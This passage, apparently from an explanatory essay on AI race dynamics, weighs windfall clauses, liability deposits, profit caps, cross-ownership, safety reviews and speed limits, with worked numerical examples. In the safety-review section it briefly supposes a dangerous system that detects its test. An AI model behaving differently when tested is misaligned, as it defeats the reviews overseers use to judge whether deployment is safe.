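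Teams could also sign later, once they know who is ahead. At enmity 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 has a 20 percent chance of building a safe AI. With *w* at 0.2, a clause covering 83 percent of the prize would let it take full precautions without being overtaken, raising its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.83. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions without the clause gains nothing from signing.

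Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would seldom want to leave during the race. If both teams in the example have pledged half the prize, only a leader more than 0.9 ahead would want to leave, and such a lead occurs in 1 percent of races. But the temptation is strongest once a safe AGI exists, when the winner always gains by refusing to pay, and the model ends before that point.

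### Holding the winner to its promise

A company that owed large payments under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. But a company prepared to break the contract might also withhold that AI.

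Even a winner that obeyed the courts might find it cheaper to break the promise. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, examines how English courts would handle such a breach. Judges award no damages for losses they consider "remote speculation", and AGI profits could look speculative until they arrive. If a developer sold its technology to an honest buyer shortly before then, a court would not undo the sale. The student recommends promising a unique class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to deliver something that has no substitute.

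Doubts about enforcement weaken the clause's effect on safety even before anyone goes to court. Suppose the two teams that pledged half the prize think there is a 40 percent chance that the winner will pay. The pledge then works like a pledge of one fifth, and the risk of disaster in the no-information case is 40 percent instead of 10. If they expect that no court could make the winner pay, the risk returns to 50 percent.

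The brackets would also let a company reduce its payment by splitting up. If a company with a profit of 2 percent of world output split into two equal companies, their combined payment would be over 90 percent lower. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by counting a company's subsidiaries together. But if AGI gave several independent companies profits of 1 percent of world output each, they would all still owe very little.

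Careful developers might also lose funding. If two labs are equally likely to win and one has pledged half its winnings, an investor who cares only about profit will prefer the other. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection seriously because the companies most willing to make such a pledge may be the ones they most want to win. They propose paying the distributor in shares. The company could then sell new investors preferred shares, which have a prior claim on the windfall, so that its earlier owners bear the cost of the pledge. However, offering new investors more would leave less for the public.

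Signing could also lower a company's wage costs. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so even a much smaller saving could make up for some lost investment.

### Paying the runner-up or charging for failure

In Tan's model of two developers deciding when to deploy, the winner shares the prize with its rival rather than with the public. In the earlier example, an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of working safely, and a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000. Each developer would rather lead than follow if the AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deployment is worthwhile for the two together only if the AGI is worth more than 512.5, because a catastrophe would cost them 2,000 in total.

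*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the runner-up's share, *S*\*, at which the developers' own threshold rises to this higher level:

*S*\* = (1 − *p*) × *D* / (*I* + 2 × (1 − *p*) × *D*)

With these figures, the required share is 49 percent. If a catastrophe cost each developer only 100, it would be 40 percent. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share must be to an even split, at which being first brings no extra money. Tan suggests a windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but a clause that pays charities would give a rival company much less than 49 percent.

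Tan's other remedy is to make the leader alone pay an extra amount *K* if its AGI is unsafe. Unlike the cost of a catastrophe, this liability falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out of the decision, and the threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *K*) / *p*

A liability of 500 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 137.5. Raising it to 512.5 requires a liability of 2,000, twice one developer's loss, because the leader must also take its rival's loss into account. The liability would have to be far larger if the leader also had to account for the harm to everyone else.

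Tan would require developers to deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that killed everyone. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit whether or not any harm followed. The deposit could be smaller because a certain loss of 400 deters a developer as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 2,000. But a developer would keep its money if the certifier approved a dangerous system by mistake, so the scheme would depend on how reliable the certificate was.

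Sharing changes what the developers receive if the AGI works, and liability changes what the leader pays if it fails. Combining them raises the threshold more than either does alone. Giving the runner-up a quarter of the prize raises it from 12.5 to 25, a liability of 500 raises it from 12.5 to 137.5, and the two together raise it to 275.

Liability also rewards safety work, because a developer that halves its risk also halves the damages it expects to pay. Sharing the prize helps where liability may fail because, as Tan points out, a developer that expects to lose everything by coming second may be willing to lose a deposit to come first.

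People may respond to penalties less than mathematical models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent.

No company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so Tan thinks liability is most useful against severe accidents that people would survive. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company. Members would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to police one another and agree on minimum standards.

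### Caps, cross-ownership and public funds

Several other designs also change the gap between winning and losing. Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to each of two labs, losing 100 and disaster 0. With *μ* = 1 and no information about capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these results:

| Design | Winner receives | Loser receives | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
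| No change | 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 44% |
| Cap on the winner's profit | 300 | 100 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Each lab's owners hold 20% of the rival | 820 | 280 | 0.66 | 24% |
| Winner pays the loser 300 | 700 | 400 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Public fund owns 30% of both labs, without votes | 700 | 70 | 0.90 | 44% |

In this model, two labs take full precautions if the loser gets at least half of what the winner gets. With five labs, each loser must get at least 80 percent, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows.

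A cap has to be low to do much good. A limit of 900 in this example would still leave a 44 percent risk. A low cap makes it harder to raise money, which helps explain why OpenAI gave up its own cap in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that some shareholders would reach the limit and could never receive another dividend.

Cross-ownership takes nothing away from investors as a group. An investor who owned equal shares of two rival labs would not care which one won. But cross-ownership would have less effect on founders and staff, who make many of the decisions about safety. Companies that own parts of each other also have less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities might object.

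The public fund in the table doesn't lower the risk, because it takes the same proportion from the winner and the loser. It could lower the risk by voting its shares. A fund that owned 30 percent of both labs would receive 330 whichever won, so it would have good reason to vote for caution. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and gives the votes and dividends to a wide group, perhaps everyone in the world.

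Buying enough shares would be very expensive, and company defences commonly stop an unwelcome buyer from getting more than 10 or 15 percent. Alphabet's share structure rules out such a purchase. If the American government took the shares instead, it would face fierce opposition and might have to pay compensation.

The prize could also depend on proof of safety. Suppose a careless lab has a 60 percent chance of finishing first and a 30 percent chance of failing a safety review, and being careful would change those chances to 50 percent and 5 percent. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, the lab is more likely to win by being careless. If the winner must also pass the review, the lab has a 42 percent chance of collecting the prize if it is careless and a 47.5 percent chance if it is careful. If the prize passed to the next lab when the first one failed the review, a lab that had fallen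 behind would also have a reason to stay careful.

The reviewers would have to recognise a dangerous system even if it detected the test. They would also need a reward to withhold. A government can refuse to pay a cash prize, but a developer already using AGI has most of its reward, so the review would have to come before deployment, as Tan's certificate does.

### Who would join for the consolation prize

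Paying the losers could attract labs that have little hope of winning. In the earlier patent-race example, each lab costs 5, the winner gets 100 and nineteen labs enter. If a government paid every loser 4, which is still less than the cost of entering, 93 labs would enter. The race models suggest that the extra entrants could undo the safety benefit of paying losers. When teams don't know their capabilities, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity while doubling the number of teams leaves safety unchanged.

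The number of labs that enter depends on who pays and who receives the money. If the winner pays the losers out of its prize of 100, equally matched labs expect the same reward as before, and nineteen still enter. If the winner gives half its prize to the public, only nine enter. A windfall clause therefore discourages entry, while an outside subsidy for losers encourages it.

Governments could pay only labs that were already competing when the scheme began. Mortensen's rule, under which the winner pays each loser for its lost chance of winning, would also give almost nothing to an entrant with almost no chance. Unlike payments, which can attract entrants, a large deposit keeps labs out, but those that couldn't afford it might include small, careful ones.

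### Changing the prize or limiting speed

In Gan's main case, cutting the prize for being first to a third of its size lowers the risk of catastrophe about as much as a common rule that delays AGI by at most a year. Halving the sensitivity to speed has a similar effect, lowering the risk from 75 to 49 percent. A government might achieve part of that halving by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model, without touching anyone's profits.

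A stricter common rule could achieve more than any change to the prize, because it would also make labs take account of the danger they create for one another. It would work whatever the reason for the race. A lab that hurries because it distrusts its rivals, or because it wants to cure diseases sooner, would ignore a smaller prize but would still have to obey the rule.

A speed limit leaves a lab with a strong reason to cheat, because a secret lead is worth as much as before. Narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes would weaken that reason. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm gains 30 percent from a year of progress and its rival loses 20 percent, and an endless race can be an equilibrium at hazard rates up to 15 percent a year. If sharing reduced the gain to 20 percent and the rival's loss to 10, that maximum would fall to 10 percent, so an endless race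 would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 12 percent.

Monitoring would help labs trust one another, but it could also set off a final race to deploy. Tan expects labs to relax while they can see that no rival is close to deployment. Once one lab gets close, another may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize, so that the trailing lab has less to lose by waiting.

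Both approaches can run into competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harms, and thinks they could distinguish agreements on safety and pace from agreements on prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that the US government create specific ways for labs to coordinate on safety while preserving the aims of competition policy. An agreement to share profits might be harder to defend than one to slow down, since companies that share profits have less reason to compete for customers.

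A speed limit has to be enforced before companies have AGI, while courts and governments can still control them, but a windfall clause has to be enforced afterwards, when the winner may be strong enough to refuse to pay. Governments could avoid that problem by collecting deposits before deployment, or by putting voting shares in public hands before any company wins the race.
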